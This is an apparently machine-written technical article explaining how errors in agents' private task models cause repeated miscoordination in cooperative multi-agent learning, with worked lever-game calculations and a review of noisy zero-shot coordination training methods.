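# How ignoring errors in the task model harms coordination between learning agents, especially over repeated interactions

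## What it means for agents to share a task but not a model of it

In cooperative multi-agent systems, several robots, vehicles or programs act separately towards one goal. Each chooses its actions using a model of the task, which describes what outcomes are worth, how the world responds to actions, and what the other team members can see and do. Different developers build these models from different data and for different sensors, so two team members seldom have the same model, and both models may well be wrong. An agent can ignore this and plan as though everyone had the same correct model, or it can allow for the errors. The choice affects a single interaction between agents, and it can affect a long series of interactions much more.

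*Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) describes an earthquake zone where robots from several manufacturers work together, each with slightly different sensors or readings of its surroundings. In an example with invented numbers, two robots, A and B, must each choose between a northern and a southern site without being able to communicate. The rubble is too heavy for one robot, so digging together is worth 9 points in the north and 8 in the south, and digging alone is worth nothing. A's software values the northern site at 10 and the southern at 8, while B's software values them at 7 and 9. A therefore drives north, B drives south, and they rescue nobody, although digging together at either site would have worked.

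*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classes such cases as miscoordination, the failure of agents with the same goal to fit their actions together. "Same" here means identical, as with A and B, who win or lose as a team. Two robots that each want to be first at the site have goals that are only symmetrical. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents with identical goals and a working channel can coordinate easily, because one can announce its move, the other can follow, and neither has a reason to cheat. Coordination is hard when the agents lack the time or bandwidth to do this. A round in which the agents' actions do not fit together, like the one above, is a *mismatch*.

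### The formal task and the parts of it that can be wrong

The standard formal model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Decentralized Training and Execution in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by the following parts:

- a set of agents, here the two robots;
- a set of states, with a probability distribution over the starting state (a state is a full description of the situation, such as where the robots stand and where the survivors lie);
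- a set of actions for each agent, where one action from every agent makes up a joint action;
- a transition function, or the dynamics, which gives the probability of each next state after a joint action in the present state;
- a reward function, which assigns one number to each state and joint action for the team as a whole;
- a set of observations for each agent, and an observation function, which gives the probability that the agents see particular things after a joint action has led to a particular state;
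- a horizon, the number of steps until the task ends, or else a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

The task is cooperative because the agents share a single reward, and decentralised because each agent receives its own observations. No agent sees the state directly. Each acts on its local history, which is the sequence of its own actions and observations, and its policy maps every such history to an action. Together, the agents' policies form a joint policy π, whose value J(π) is the total reward the team can expect from it.

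This definition describes the task without specifying what the agents know about it. *Task misspecification* is a difference between the task an agent believes it is in and the *true task*, which determines the score. In the rescue case, the error is in the reward function. It could instead be in the dynamics, for example if B's simulator gave a damaged staircase a 5% chance of collapse when the real chance was 30%.

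Errors about the partner's abilities are less obvious, and Anwar and colleagues built two test environments around them. In one, two agents search a grid for mines that give a reward only when both agents stand on them. A fast agent moves at every time step and a slow one at every fourth, and neither knows the other's speed beforehand, so an agent may set off for a distant, high-reward mine that its partner has no time to reach. In the other, the agents stand on opposite sides of a barrier and must occupy corresponding squares and guess each other's secret token. Squares further from the barrier give larger rewards, but an agent that overestimates how far its partner can see will back away until the partner loses sight of the token. In Dec-POMDP terms, the speed error is about the effects of the partner's actions, and the sight error is about the partner's observation function. An agent can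 make either error even when it knows the value of every square exactly.

### Three kinds of ignorance

An agent may be unable to see the state, have a wrong model of the task, or have a wrong model of its partner's policy. These problems have different remedies, though they are easy to confuse.

The Dec-POMDP already accounts for agents that do not see the state, through its observation function. *Action-Consistent Decentralized Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs and Limited Data Sharing* (Kundu, Shimron and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two robots head for a common goal and must avoid obstacles and each other. They have the same reward function, and each has the correct model of how both of them move and what both can sense. But each has made one observation that the other lacks. Each computes the best joint action from what it has seen, they get different results,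 and they collide.

Agents can agree on a plan that is still a poor one. Shimron and Indelman (2025), in *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs*, describe two fire-detection robots that have each checked their own cell and found it empty. Each is sure of its own cell and unsure of its partner's, so both conclude that they should swap places. Had they pooled their observations, both would have gone to inspect a third cell. Exchanging observations solves the problem in these examples, and much of both papers is about deciding when an exchange is worth the communication it requires. Once the robots have exchanged all their observations, they hold the same belief about the state, because they share the models that turn data into beliefs.

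A model of the task can still be wrong after that exchange. Suppose A and B repair the radio and send each other every camera frame. A's software may still value the northern site at 10 and B's at 7, because the two programs convert the same frames into different values. The robots would have to compare the programs, or at least their outputs, to discover the difference.

An agent can also understand the task perfectly and be wrong about its partner's policy. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes two robots that meet head-on and can avoid a crash by swerving. It works equally well for both to swerve left or both to swerve right. Each robot knows this and sees the other clearly, but if they were trained separately and each settled on a side at random, they would crash half the time.

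The rescue robots show how an error about the task leads to an error about the partner. Both robots run the same planning program, which finds the best joint action and has each robot do its part, and both know this. A runs the program with its own values for the sites, gets "both go north", and predicts that B will go there. B runs it with its own values and gets "both go south". A is right about how B plans but predicts the wrong site because it used its own values instead of B's. The prediction is wrong because the two models differ, not because of how far either is from the truth. If B's software had valued the north at 12 and the south at 8, its estimate for the north would have been less accurate, but the robots would have met.

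Anwar and colleagues note that research on robust multi-agent learning has mostly concerned hostile partners, uncertainty about the state, and uncertainty about the partner's policy. Researchers have also studied robustness to wrong rewards or dynamics extensively, but mostly for an agent acting alone, with no partner planning from a different model of the task.

### Training together and playing apart

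What an agent expects of its partner depends on how it learned. In *self-play*, the usual method, one learning process controls all the agents and adjusts their policies to maximise their joint score, J(π₁, π₂). *Cross-play* takes one agent from each of two independent training runs and scores them as a team. Agents can do perfectly in self-play and badly in cross-play, as the swerving robots do.

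*Zero-shot coordination* (ZSC) is the problem of acting well with an independently trained partner without earlier contact or agreement. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) ask which learning rule designers should all adopt if they will build agents separately for tasks they do not know in advance. Each designer trains a complete team by that rule, then sends one member to play with members from the other designers' teams. In the older problem of ad hoc teamwork, one agent learns to fit in with whatever teammates it finds, whereas in ZSC every agent has trained to play with strangers.

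Hu and colleagues illustrate their solution with a ten-lever game. Two agents each pull one lever and earn its payoff only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained together by self-play settle arbitrarily on one of the nine and score 1, but agents from separate runs agree with probability only 1/9, for an expected score of about 0.11. Their alternative, *other-play*, trains each agent with partners whose lever labels have been shuffled in ways that leave the task unchanged. Formally, it maximises the expected score J(π₁, φ(π₂)), averaged over all such relabellings φ. The nine equal levers can be swapped with one another, so an agent cannot rely on its partner to choose the same one. The 0.9 lever has a unique payoff and cannot be swapped, so agents trained separately by other-play all choose it and score 0.9.

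Relabelling does not remove every ambiguity, especially when a task has more than one round. Treutlein and colleagues consider a game with two levers and two rounds, with 1 point for a match and −1 for a miss, where each agent sees the other's first choice before the second round. Both agents must guess in the first round. If they match, they can both repeat the lever or both switch to the other one. These two conventions score equally under other-play, because a pair that shares either one expects half a point in total. A repeater paired with a switcher expects to lose half a point, because every match in the first round leads to a miss in the second. Treutlein and colleagues therefore add a tie-breaking rule, but they object that an arbitrary rule is the sort of prior agreement that ZSC should exclude. They would let designers share high-level ideas but no random seeds, parameters or code.

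In their formal version, each designer receives a copy of the task that differs only in the names of the agents, states, actions and observations. The payoffs, dynamics and observation probabilities are the same in every copy. Hu and colleagues likewise specify a game "commonly known among both agents". In standard ZSC, then, the agents lack shared labels but still have the same, correct model of the task.

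Assuming that agents share a model also means assuming that they know they share it, which is a stronger condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive in class knowing that the instructor will be late, but who each suppose that nobody else knows. When one of them says it aloud, no student learns anything new about the instructor, but now everyone knows that everyone knows. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) write Eφ for "everyone in the group knows φ", E²φ for "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and so on. The fact φ is *common knowledge* when Eᵏφ holds for every k. They also prove that strict common knowledge is unattainable in many practical systems. Coordination can lead to the same regress, because A should go north only if it expects B to go north,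 and B will go north only if it expects A to do so.

Anwar and colleagues observe that, for agents that learn in simulation, common knowledge of the task means that every developer has an exact copy of the same simulator. This is reasonable for Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own cards, and for the cooking game Overcooked, both common test beds whose rules fully specify the task. But rival robot makers would have to agree on every detail of an earthquake simulator or share its code. Such prior coordination fits poorly with ZSC, which otherwise treats the parties as strangers.

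The ten-lever game shows how much can depend on the assumption. Suppose two developers' simulators misstate each payoff by about a thousandth of a point, and their errors differ. No two levers then pay exactly the same, so any relabelling that moves a lever changes the game. If a developer takes the symmetries from such a simulator, other-play has nothing left to average over and becomes self-play. The agent learns to pull whichever of the nine good levers pays most in its own simulator, and its partner's simulator will probably rank a different lever first. A developer who treated nearly equal payoffs as equal would avoid this problem, but would already be allowing for error.

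### Ignoring the error or allowing for it

A *noise model* makes such an allowance precise by giving, for each true task, a probability distribution over the wrong versions an agent may hold. In the rescue case, it might add a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points to the software's estimate for each site.

A *noise-free agent* treats its own version of the task as exact and shared by its partner, even though its information may be poor. A *noise-aware agent* treats its own version, and its partner's, as uncertain evidence about the true task. If A were noise-aware, it would treat 10 and 8 as noisy readings, consider which true values could have produced them, and consider what B might do with its own readings. It could also learn from B's absence, since a partner that went south probably rates the south more highly. A noise-free A would assume that B also knew the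 north was better, and would conclude that B was faulty or unwilling. Noise-aware agents still need some common ground. In the noisy version of ZSC that Anwar and colleagues propose, they share the noise model and the range of possible true tasks, but not the task itself.

When the same agents meet repeatedly, the losses from an error can build up in two ways. The simpler is *persistence*, in which an error of constant size causes a new loss in every round. If A and B choose afresh each morning from the same fixed values, they miss each other every time and score 9 points less than they would with the best joint choice. After T mornings they have lost 9T points, and the average loss is still 9 points per morning.

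*Amplification* occurs when an error changes the agents' behaviour or their data so that the next round's error is larger. Hammond and colleagues warn of feedback loops between systems that adapt to one another, and a simple learning rule can produce one. In independent Q-learning, as Amato describes it, each agent revises the estimated value of its own action from the team's reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Suppose both robots use this rule, move the estimate for the site they visited halfway towards the latest reward, and always choose the site they rate higher. On the first morning A earns nothing in the north and cuts its estimate from 10 to 5, which increases its error about that site from 1 point to 4. B cuts its estimate for the south from 9 to 4.5. On the second morning A prefers the south, at 8 against 5, and B prefers the north, at 7 against 4.5, so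 they miss each other again. A now rates the north at 5 and the south at 4, while B rates the north at 3.5 and the south at 4.5. All four estimates are half their starting values, so each robot prefers its original site again and the cycle repeats. If each robot could earn 3 points by working alone somewhere else, both would stop trying to meet on the fifth morning.

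## How a private error causes a mismatch and why repetition prolongs it

How often two agents' choices mismatch depends on how large their errors are. The noisy lever game from Anwar and colleagues is simple enough to calculate this frequency exactly. Two agents each pull one of three levers without communicating. Each lever's true value comes from a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 2. If both agents pull the same lever, the team earns its value; otherwise it loses 2 points. Each agent sees only its own reading of every lever, which is the true value plus a random error with mean zero and standard deviation s, the agent's noise level.

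Anwar and colleagues' game has a one-round version and a sixteen-round version. In the longer one, the agents receive their readings once, at the start, and after that each agent observes only the lever its partner pulled last. The figures below are calculated from these rules, not taken from the paper's experiments.

One set of values will serve as an example throughout, with both agents at noise level 2:

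| | Lever 1 | Lever 2 | Lever 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| A's reading | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| B's reading | 5 | 8 | 6 |

A pulls lever 1 and B pulls lever 2, so the team loses 2 points. If both had pulled lever 2, the team would have earned 7.

### The chance of a mismatch in one round

Suppose there are only two levers. A and B each prefer lever 1 when their reading for lever 1 minus their reading for lever 2 is positive. They agree when these differences have the same sign, and how often this happens depends on how strongly the differences are correlated.

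A reading has variance 4 + s², where 4 is the spread of the true values and s² is the noise. A's and B's readings of the same lever have only the true value in common, so their covariance is 4. Their correlation is therefore

r = 4 / √((4 + s_A²)(4 + s_B²)).

When each agent subtracts one lever's reading from the other's, the variances and the covariance both double, so the two agents' differences have the same correlation r as their readings. Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation r have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. At noise level 2 for both agents, r is 1/2 and the agents agree two times in three.

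With three levers, both agents favour lever 1 if four differences are all positive: lever 1 must beat levers 2 and 3 in A's readings and again in B's. Adding up the same chance for each of the three levers gives

P = 1/3 + 3[arcsin r + arcsin(r/2)] / 4π + 3[arcsin² r − arcsin²(r/2)] / 4π².

The r/2 appears because A's comparison of levers 1 and 2 shares only lever 1 with B's comparison of levers 1 and 3. The formula gives 1/3, the chance level, when the readings are unrelated, and 1 when they are identical.

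| Noise level of A | Noise level of B | r | Chance of the same favourite | Average score per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 4.27 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 2.69 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 2.23 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 1.13 |

At noise level 2, the team scores 4.0 points less per round than it would with exact readings. Very little of this loss comes from choosing poor levers. If A chose for both agents using its noisy readings, the team would average 6.20, only 0.5 below the maximum. The team loses the other 3.5 points because the two agents have different errors and cannot communicate.

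The fourth row shows that accurate information for one agent does not help much in a single round. A knows every value exactly, but B's readings are so poor that the two still mismatch more than half the time.

### Why modelling the noise does not help in one round

A lever is more likely to look best if its error is positive, so an agent's highest reading is probably too high. A noise-aware agent corrects for this by moving each reading x towards the mean of 5, which gives the estimate 5 + k(x − 5), with k = 4/(4 + s²). At noise level s = 2, k is 1/2, so A's readings of 8, 6 and 3 become 6.5, 5.5 and 4, and B's readings of 5, 8 and 6 become 5, 6.5 and 5.5. These estimates are more accurate, but every reading has moved towards 5 by the same proportion, so their order is unchanged and A still favours lever 1 while B still favours lever 2.

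A must also consider what B will do. Given its own readings, a noise-aware A expects B to favour lever 1 with probability 0.53, lever 2 with probability 0.33 and lever 3 with probability 0.14. A rates lever 1 highest and is also most likely to meet B there, so it pulls lever 1, provided a match is worth more than the penalty of −2, as it nearly always is. A noise-free A is certain that B will pull lever 1, and also pulls it. The two versions of A differ only in how unexpected a mismatch would be, which doesn't affect the score in a one-round game. Anwar and colleagues make a similar point about their trained agents, which cannot exchange information in one round and have only their own readings to use.

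The result depends on the levers being alike, and it fails if one is harder to read than another. For example, if both agents read lever 1 with noise level 5 and lever 2 with noise level 0.5, they agree 58% of the time when they compare raw readings, because the large errors on lever 1 usually decide the comparison. If both correct their readings first, they largely disregard lever 1's reading and agree 82% of the time. Correction can also change which lever ranks higher when the levers come from groups with different averages. At noise level 2, a reading of 9 on a lever from a group that averages 5 is corrected to 7, while a reading of 8 on a lever from a group that averages 8 stays at 8.

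The agents also cannot use the levers' labels to coordinate. At noise level 2, a rule that both agents always pull lever 1 would score an average of 5 points per round, compared with the 2.69 they get by following their readings. Even at noise level 1, following the readings scores only 4.27. A noise-aware pair would therefore do better to ignore the readings and always pull lever 1, whereas agents with exact, shared readings would not need such a rule. But zero-shot coordination does not allow this, because swapping the labels of two levers leaves the game unchanged, as Anwar and colleagues note.

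### How a noise-free agent responds to a mismatch

In the sixteen-round game, A sees after the first round that B pulled lever 2. According to a noise-free A's model, both agents know that lever 1 is worth 8 and lever 2 only 6, so B's choice had probability zero. Such an A cannot use Bayes' rule to revise its beliefs, because doing so after an observation with probability zero would require dividing by zero. A's next action therefore depends on some other rule in its program.

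The program might simply choose the best lever again. If both agents do this, the result of the first round repeats in all sixteen. At noise level 2, the average is 16 × 0.465, or about 7.4, mismatched rounds per pair, because 53% of pairs never mismatch and the other 47% mismatch every time. In the example, A and B end with −32 points, when lever 2 would have earned them 112.

Copying the partner is no better if both agents do it. A moves to lever 2 as B moves to lever 1, and they swap again in the next round. *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games* (Kuusisto and Rönnholm, 2021) compares this to two pedestrians who meet on a pavement and keep stepping to the same side. The expected number of mismatched rounds is again 7.4.

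A mismatch can last just as long when each agent waits for the other to switch. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, study two players who choose between the same two options in endlessly repeated rounds and score only when their choices match. They show that each player can keep to its own option indefinitely, because in every round it can expect, without contradiction, that the other will see reason and switch in the next.

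Whether the waiting ends depends on what the player considered possible at the start. In one of the paper's examples, a player assigns zero probability to its partner never switching. The partner never does switch, yet the player's forecast for the next round stays the same however many refusals it sees. Any positive probability, however small, would eventually end the wait. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the player gives a 1% chance to "never" and otherwise expects a two-in-three chance of a switch in each round. Each refusal makes "never" more likely, and after four the player thinks another refusal is more likely than a switch. It then moves to its partner's option. This restores coordination if the partner stays where it is, but two players with the same doubts would both switch in the same round and still be mismatched.

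A noise-free agent can also escape repeated mismatches by keeping a record of its partner's moves. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 1996) describes two agents that each go left or right and score if they end up on the same side. Each counts its partner's past moves and chooses the best response to those frequencies. After an initial miss, they swap sides and miss again. Each has now seen its partner go once to each side, so both choose at random and have a 50% chance of choosing the same side. They get such a chance every second round, so the probability that they have still not coordinated by round k is 1/2^⌊k/2⌋.

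This depends on the counts being exactly tied. In a version where moves sometimes fail and the agents see only where each ended up, the counts stay slightly uneven, and the agents may keep swapping until a move fails. Boutilier found that the more reliable the moves, the longer the agents took to coordinate.

The same counting rule works for A and B, but slowly. Suppose each starts with a count of one for every lever and trusts its own readings completely. They choose different levers for five rounds, swapping each time. In the sixth, they both choose lever 2, because A has seen B on it often enough to go there, and B's higher reading for lever 2 outweighs the times it has seen A on lever 1. So agents that ignore errors in their model of the payoffs can still recover if they learn about each other's behaviour, but in this case they mismatch five times when one mismatch would have been enough.

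### What a noise-aware agent can learn from a mismatch

If A is noise-aware, it gave B's choice of lever 2 a probability of 0.33, so the choice is unremarkable. A can infer from it that B probably had a high reading for lever 2 and a lower one for lever 1. If A updates by Bayes' rule, its estimate for lever 2 rises from 5.5 to about 6.2 and its estimate for lever 1 falls from 6.5 to about 6.0, so it now prefers lever 2. B makes the same calculation about A's choice and ends with about 5.8 for lever 1 and 6.0 for lever 2, so it still prefers lever 2. If each agent pulls the lever it now rates higher, both pull lever 2, the best lever, in the second round.

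They meet because A's original preference was weaker than B's. If both had strong preferences, both would stay, and if both had weak ones, they would swap. The agents need some further difference between them to decide who moves.

A known difference in noise level is enough to settle which agent should switch after a mismatch. Suppose A reads the levers exactly and B has noise level 5, and both know this. After a mismatch, B should move to A's lever and A should stay, which limits the pair to a single mismatched round. This also scores better than A deferring to B, because when the two disagree, A's lever is worth 6.5 points on average and B's 4.5. Over sixteen rounds, the team averages about 103 points if B defers to A, 87 if A defers to B, and 36 if both repeat their choices. Two agents with exact readings would average 107, so deferring to A prevents nearly all the loss that B's poor readings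 would otherwise cause. Anwar and colleagues report that agents trained across many noise levels also performed about as well in this case as a pair with exact readings.

Even a small difference in noise is enough to decide who moves. With noise levels of 1.9 and 2.1, the chance of a first mismatch is still 0.47, but deference reduces the expected number of mismatched rounds from 7.4 to 0.47. This requires the agents to agree about whose readings are better. If each believes its own are better, both stay, and if each believes its own are worse, they swap. The shared noise model that Anwar and colleagues assume ensures this agreement. Without it, an error about whose readings are better could prolong a mismatch just as an error about the levers could.

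### When neither agent has better information

If the noise levels are equal, the agents have no basis in the game for deciding which of them should move. Zero-shot coordination also rules out agreeing beforehand that A will move, because the designers do not share names for the agents.

They can still choose at random. Suppose that after a mismatch each agent switches to its partner's lever with probability p. They meet if exactly one of them switches, which has probability 2p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 1/2, which gives them an even chance of meeting in each round until they do. After that, they keep choosing the same lever. Kuusisto and Rönnholm call this the wait-or-move protocol and prove that it is the fastest rule, on average, when there are two levers. After a first mismatch, it takes two more rounds on average, including the one in which the agents meet, however many levers there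 were at the start.

Treutlein and colleagues derive the corresponding formula for their two-lever game, where a match earns 1 point and a miss costs 1. If p is now each agent's chance of repeating its choice, the expected reward in the round after a miss is 2p(1 − p) − [p² + (1 − p)²]. They say this is zero for any p, but it simplifies to −(2p − 1)², which is zero only at p = 1/2 and negative otherwise. Their conclusion still holds, because it needs only that the expected reward is never above zero. The error matters here, though, because it would imply that tossing a coin is no better than always repeating.

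In the lever game, a pair at noise level 2 that tosses coins has an average of about 0.93 mismatched rounds out of sixteen. The first round contributes 0.465, and failed tosses add almost the same again. The coins must be independent because, as Kuusisto and Rönnholm point out, two computers with the same pseudorandom number generator could stay synchronised and swap for ever. Two copies of one program started from the same seed would have this problem.

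With three levers, the agents can also guarantee that they match by the second round. If A pulls one lever and B another, both can then pull the one neither has touched, without having to agree on who should move. Goyal and Janssen trace this rule to earlier work by Crawford and Haller, and argue that for three equally good options it is the only pair of strategies that is best for both players. Kuusisto and Rönnholm calculate that agents using it take 1⅔ rounds on average to coordinate, counting from the first round, compared with 2⅓ for wait-or-move. They also prove that no rule can guarantee coordination when the number of options is even.

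Both papers treat the options as equally valuable, so only the speed of coordination matters. In the noisy lever game, the lever left untouched after a mismatch is the one neither agent favoured. At noise level 2, it is worth 3.9 points on average, compared with 5.5 for the levers the agents pulled. The agents can be certain of meeting on the untouched lever, but this is the better choice only when four or fewer rounds remain. After a mismatch in round one, fifteen rounds remain, so the agents do better by choosing at random between the two levers they pulled until they match.

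| Response to a mismatch | Expected mismatched rounds out of 16 | Average total score |
|---|---|---|
| Both repeat, or both copy | 7.4 | 43 |
| Both pull the untouched lever | 0.47 | 85 |
| Both toss a coin | 0.93 | 92 |
| The noisier agent defers | 0.47 | 96 |

The last row uses noise levels of 1.9 and 2.1, and the others use 2 for both agents.

All three successful responses assume that the agents stay on a lever once they have met there. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) gives examples of players who use past successes as precedents to maintain coordination. Goyal and Janssen object that players cannot infer from a success alone that they should repeat it, so one may repeat its choice while the other switches, as in the two-round lever game. The objection is weaker when the agents meet in the first round of the lever game, because both then rate that lever above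 the others and have a reason to stay. If they meet after a coin toss, one may still prefer its original lever, so they need a shared convention of staying.

### How the loss grows with the number of rounds

Let m be the chance of a mismatch in the first round and T the number of rounds. A pair that always repeats its choices expects mT mismatches. A pair that tosses coins expects m(2 − 2^(1−T)), which stays below 2m however long the game lasts, and a pair that can defer expects m. At noise level 2, the repeating pair would expect about 47 mismatches over a hundred rounds, and each of the other pairs would expect fewer than one. The repeating pair's mismatches add up because the first one persists, while the errors in the readings never grow.

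The coin-tossing pair has a bounded number of mismatches, but its total loss keeps growing. Because its readings are still imperfect, it sometimes settles on a lever that is not the best, and it loses about 0.5 points per round this way for as long as the game lasts. Mismatches add about 7 points to its total loss. The repeating pair loses 4.0 points per round. The advantage of modelling the noise is zero in the first round and grows by about 3.5 points per round once the coin-tossing pair has settled.

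This comparison holds only if the same task continues across rounds. If the levers took new values and the agents received new readings every round, each round would be a separate one-round game. Past mismatches would provide no information about the present levers, and noise-aware agents would also average 7.4 mismatches in sixteen rounds. The agents must also be able to see each other's choices. With three levers, an agent that learned only that the choices didn't match would not know which of the other two its partner had chosen.

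Sometimes it is enough for one agent to model the noise. If B keeps repeating its choice and A tosses a coin after each mismatch, they have an even chance of meeting in each round, just as they would if both tossed coins. The same is true if B always copies A's last move, because they meet as soon as A repeats a move. The loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds only when both agents respond to a mismatch in a fixed way that reproduces it.

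Anwar and colleagues do not list the reward among the things the agents observe in the longer game. Even if the agents did observe it, A could be penalized for a mismatch sixteen times without learning anything about its readings, because the penalty is 2 points whatever the levers are worth, and A's wrong model predicts the same penalty. Only a match reveals a lever's true value. If A and B both chose lever 2, A would receive 7 points instead of the 6 it had read. A noise-free agent could then discover its error, but only if its program allowed for wrong readings.

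## Training agents on noisy versions of the task

In the lever game, one can work out by hand how A and B should respond to a mismatch. Few tasks are simple enough for that, so developers would want agents to learn such responses in training. Anwar and colleagues tried this by training agents on many tasks and showing each agent only its own noisy version of each one. They call the problem noisy zero-shot coordination and compared three ways of training for it.

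### Turning an unknown task into a hidden state

Each episode has one true task, E*, which is a complete Dec-POMDP drawn from a probability distribution P(E). Agent A never sees E*. It receives a version E_A drawn from its own noise model, P_A(E_A | E*), and B receives a version E_B drawn from P_B(E_B | E*). P(E) and both noise models are common knowledge, but each agent's version is private. In the earlier example, E* contains the lever values 6, 7 and 4, and E_A contains A's readings of 8, 6 and 3.

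Existing methods for zero-shot coordination need a task that the agents know exactly, so Anwar and colleagues construct a larger Dec-POMDP that meets this condition:

1. A state of the larger task is a pair (s, E), which combines an ordinary state with the true task.
2. At the start of an episode, s comes from the usual starting distribution and E from P(E).
3. If the true task is E_i, a joint action a leads from (s, E_i) to (s′, E_i) with the probability T_i(s, a, s′) that it has in E_i. Moving to a pair with a different task has probability zero, so the true task stays fixed throughout the episode.
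4. The reward is the one that E_i assigns.
5. A observes whatever it would observe in E_i, together with its private version E_A, and B likewise observes E_B.

The actions and the horizon stay the same. The agents now know which tasks are possible and how they work, but not which one they are in. They are therefore uncertain only about the state, which a Dec-POMDP already allows for. Each agent can form a belief about which task is the true one and revise it during play.

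The construction works for any number of agents. If the possible tasks have different sets of states, the larger task must include every state from all of those sets, because otherwise the list of states would reveal something about E*.

The state in the published definition contains E* but not E_A or E_B, which leaves open whether E_A and E_B stay fixed during an episode. If the noise models supplied a new version at every step, an agent at noise level 2 could reduce its noise level to 0.5 by averaging sixteen readings. The lever experiments avoid this by showing the readings only at the first step. In general, E_A and E_B should also be part of the hidden state, fixed at the start of the episode.

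The reduction produces a familiar type of problem, but it is still hard to solve. Shimron and Indelman note that most planning methods for Dec-POMDPs assume all agents begin with beliefs based on the same information, but A and B begin the larger task with different information. Anwar and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning, which adjusts policies by trial and error and does not have to compute these beliefs explicitly.

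### The objective and the training methods

In ordinary zero-shot coordination, training looks for the policy π_A that maximises the average of

J(π_A(· | E), π_B(· | E), E)

over tasks E from P(E) and partners π_B from some distribution of training partners. Both policies depend on the exact task. In the noisy problem, the quantity to average is

J(π_A(· | E_A, P_A, P_B), π_B(· | E_B, P_A, P_B), E*).

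Each policy now depends on the agent's version of the task and the two noise models, but is still scored on the true task. An agent that relies too heavily on its version therefore scores lower during training. To train this way, a developer needs a simulator that generates true tasks and errors in realistic proportions, but doesn't need to know which task the agents will eventually face.

The methods differ mainly in the training partners they provide. For the lever games, Anwar and colleagues use *noisy other-play*, which is other-play applied to the larger task. Shuffling the lever labels also shuffles the values and readings to match.

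For two more complicated games on grids, they adapt maximum-entropy population training. This method first trains a varied population of agents by self-play with the modified reward

R(s, a) − α log[(1/n) Σ π_i(a | s)],

where n is the size of the population and π_i(a | s) is the probability that member i takes action a in state s. The extra term is larger for actions that the population rarely takes, which encourages the members to differ. A final agent then trains with the members, and more often with those it coordinates with badly. In the noisy version, this agent starts without noise, and the noise rises gradually to its full level. Anwar and colleagues found that agents did not learn good policies without this gradual increase.

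*Meta-training* randomly selects a noise model for each episode, then uses it to produce the agents' versions of the task. In the lever games, the two agents' noise levels are drawn uniformly between 0 and 5, and each agent observes both. The formulation does not change, because a mixture of noise models is itself a noise model.

| Game | Steps | Training with a fixed noise model | What meta-training varies |
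|---|---|---|---|
| One-round levers | 1 | One fixed pair of noise levels | Both noise levels, from 0 to 5 |
| Repeated levers | 16 | One fixed pair of noise levels | Both noise levels, from 0 to 5 |
| Coordinated exploration | 32 | Noisy mine values, partner of equal speed | The partner's speed |
| SyncSight | 16 | Noisy square values, partner with equal view | The partner's view |

All the agents use a neural network with memory. Training took 20 million time steps in each lever game, 300 million in coordinated exploration and 500 million in SyncSight.

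### What an error can cost in the grid games

Coordinated exploration is the mine-searching game in which agents move at different speeds. They start in one corner of an 8 × 8 grid, and each sees only the 3 × 3 block around it. Three mines in random places are worth about 10, 10 and 20 points, and a fourth in a fixed place is worth 1. A key in the opposite corner triples all later rewards if both agents stand on it at once. In 32 time steps, a fast agent acts 32 times, a medium one 16 times and a slow one 8 times. If agents cannot move diagonally, the key is 14 moves away, so a slow agent cannot reach it and a medium one can reach it with at most two moves left.

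The agents also read the mines' values with errors, but these matter much less than errors about the partner's speed. The true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 2, so an agent reads a given 10-point mine as better than the 20-point one less than 1% of the time.

In SyncSight, the game with the barrier and the secret tokens, each agent has a strip of 3 rows and 6 columns. The average reward rises from 4 points in the column next to the barrier to 24 in the farthest. Each token has nine possible values and changes at every step. The penalty for failing to match squares or to guess both tokens is 1 point. An agent knows how many columns ahead it can see, but it reads its partner's range correctly 50% of the time, is off by one 30% of the time and is off by two 20% of the time.

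Suppose A can see five columns ahead and B can see three. When both stand in column k, counted from the barrier, they are 2k − 1 columns apart, so they can both see each other's tokens only in the first two columns. The second column earns them 8 points on average. If A wrongly believes that B can also see five columns, it will expect them to succeed in the third column, which earns 12. But B would have to guess A's token there. If B follows A to the third column, the pair will average 12 × 1/9 − 1 × 8/9, or about 0.4 points per step, instead of 8.

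Errors about payoffs matter more here than in coordinated exploration. The three squares in a column have true values and reading errors with a standard deviation of 2, so choosing a row is very similar to the lever game at noise level 2.

### How the three training schemes compared

Anwar and colleagues tested the agents in cross-play. In all four games, self-play agents coordinated well with the partners they had trained with and generally poorly with others. The lever game suggests that this happens because separate training runs may settle on different rules. At noise level 2, always pulling lever 1 scores better in one round than following the readings, but another run may settle on a different lever. If each run picks its lever at random, agents from different runs match a third of the time and average about 0.33 points.

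Agents that trained with noisy other-play or the population method, under a fixed noise model, coordinated better with strangers. They did best with partners that had the same noise model. When one agent had better information than the other, they did only as well as if both had the worse information. The rules of the lever game give an idea of how many points this loses. Two agents at noise level 5 that toss coins after a mismatch would average about 81 points over sixteen rounds, while a pair in which one agent has exact readings and the other defers would average about 103.

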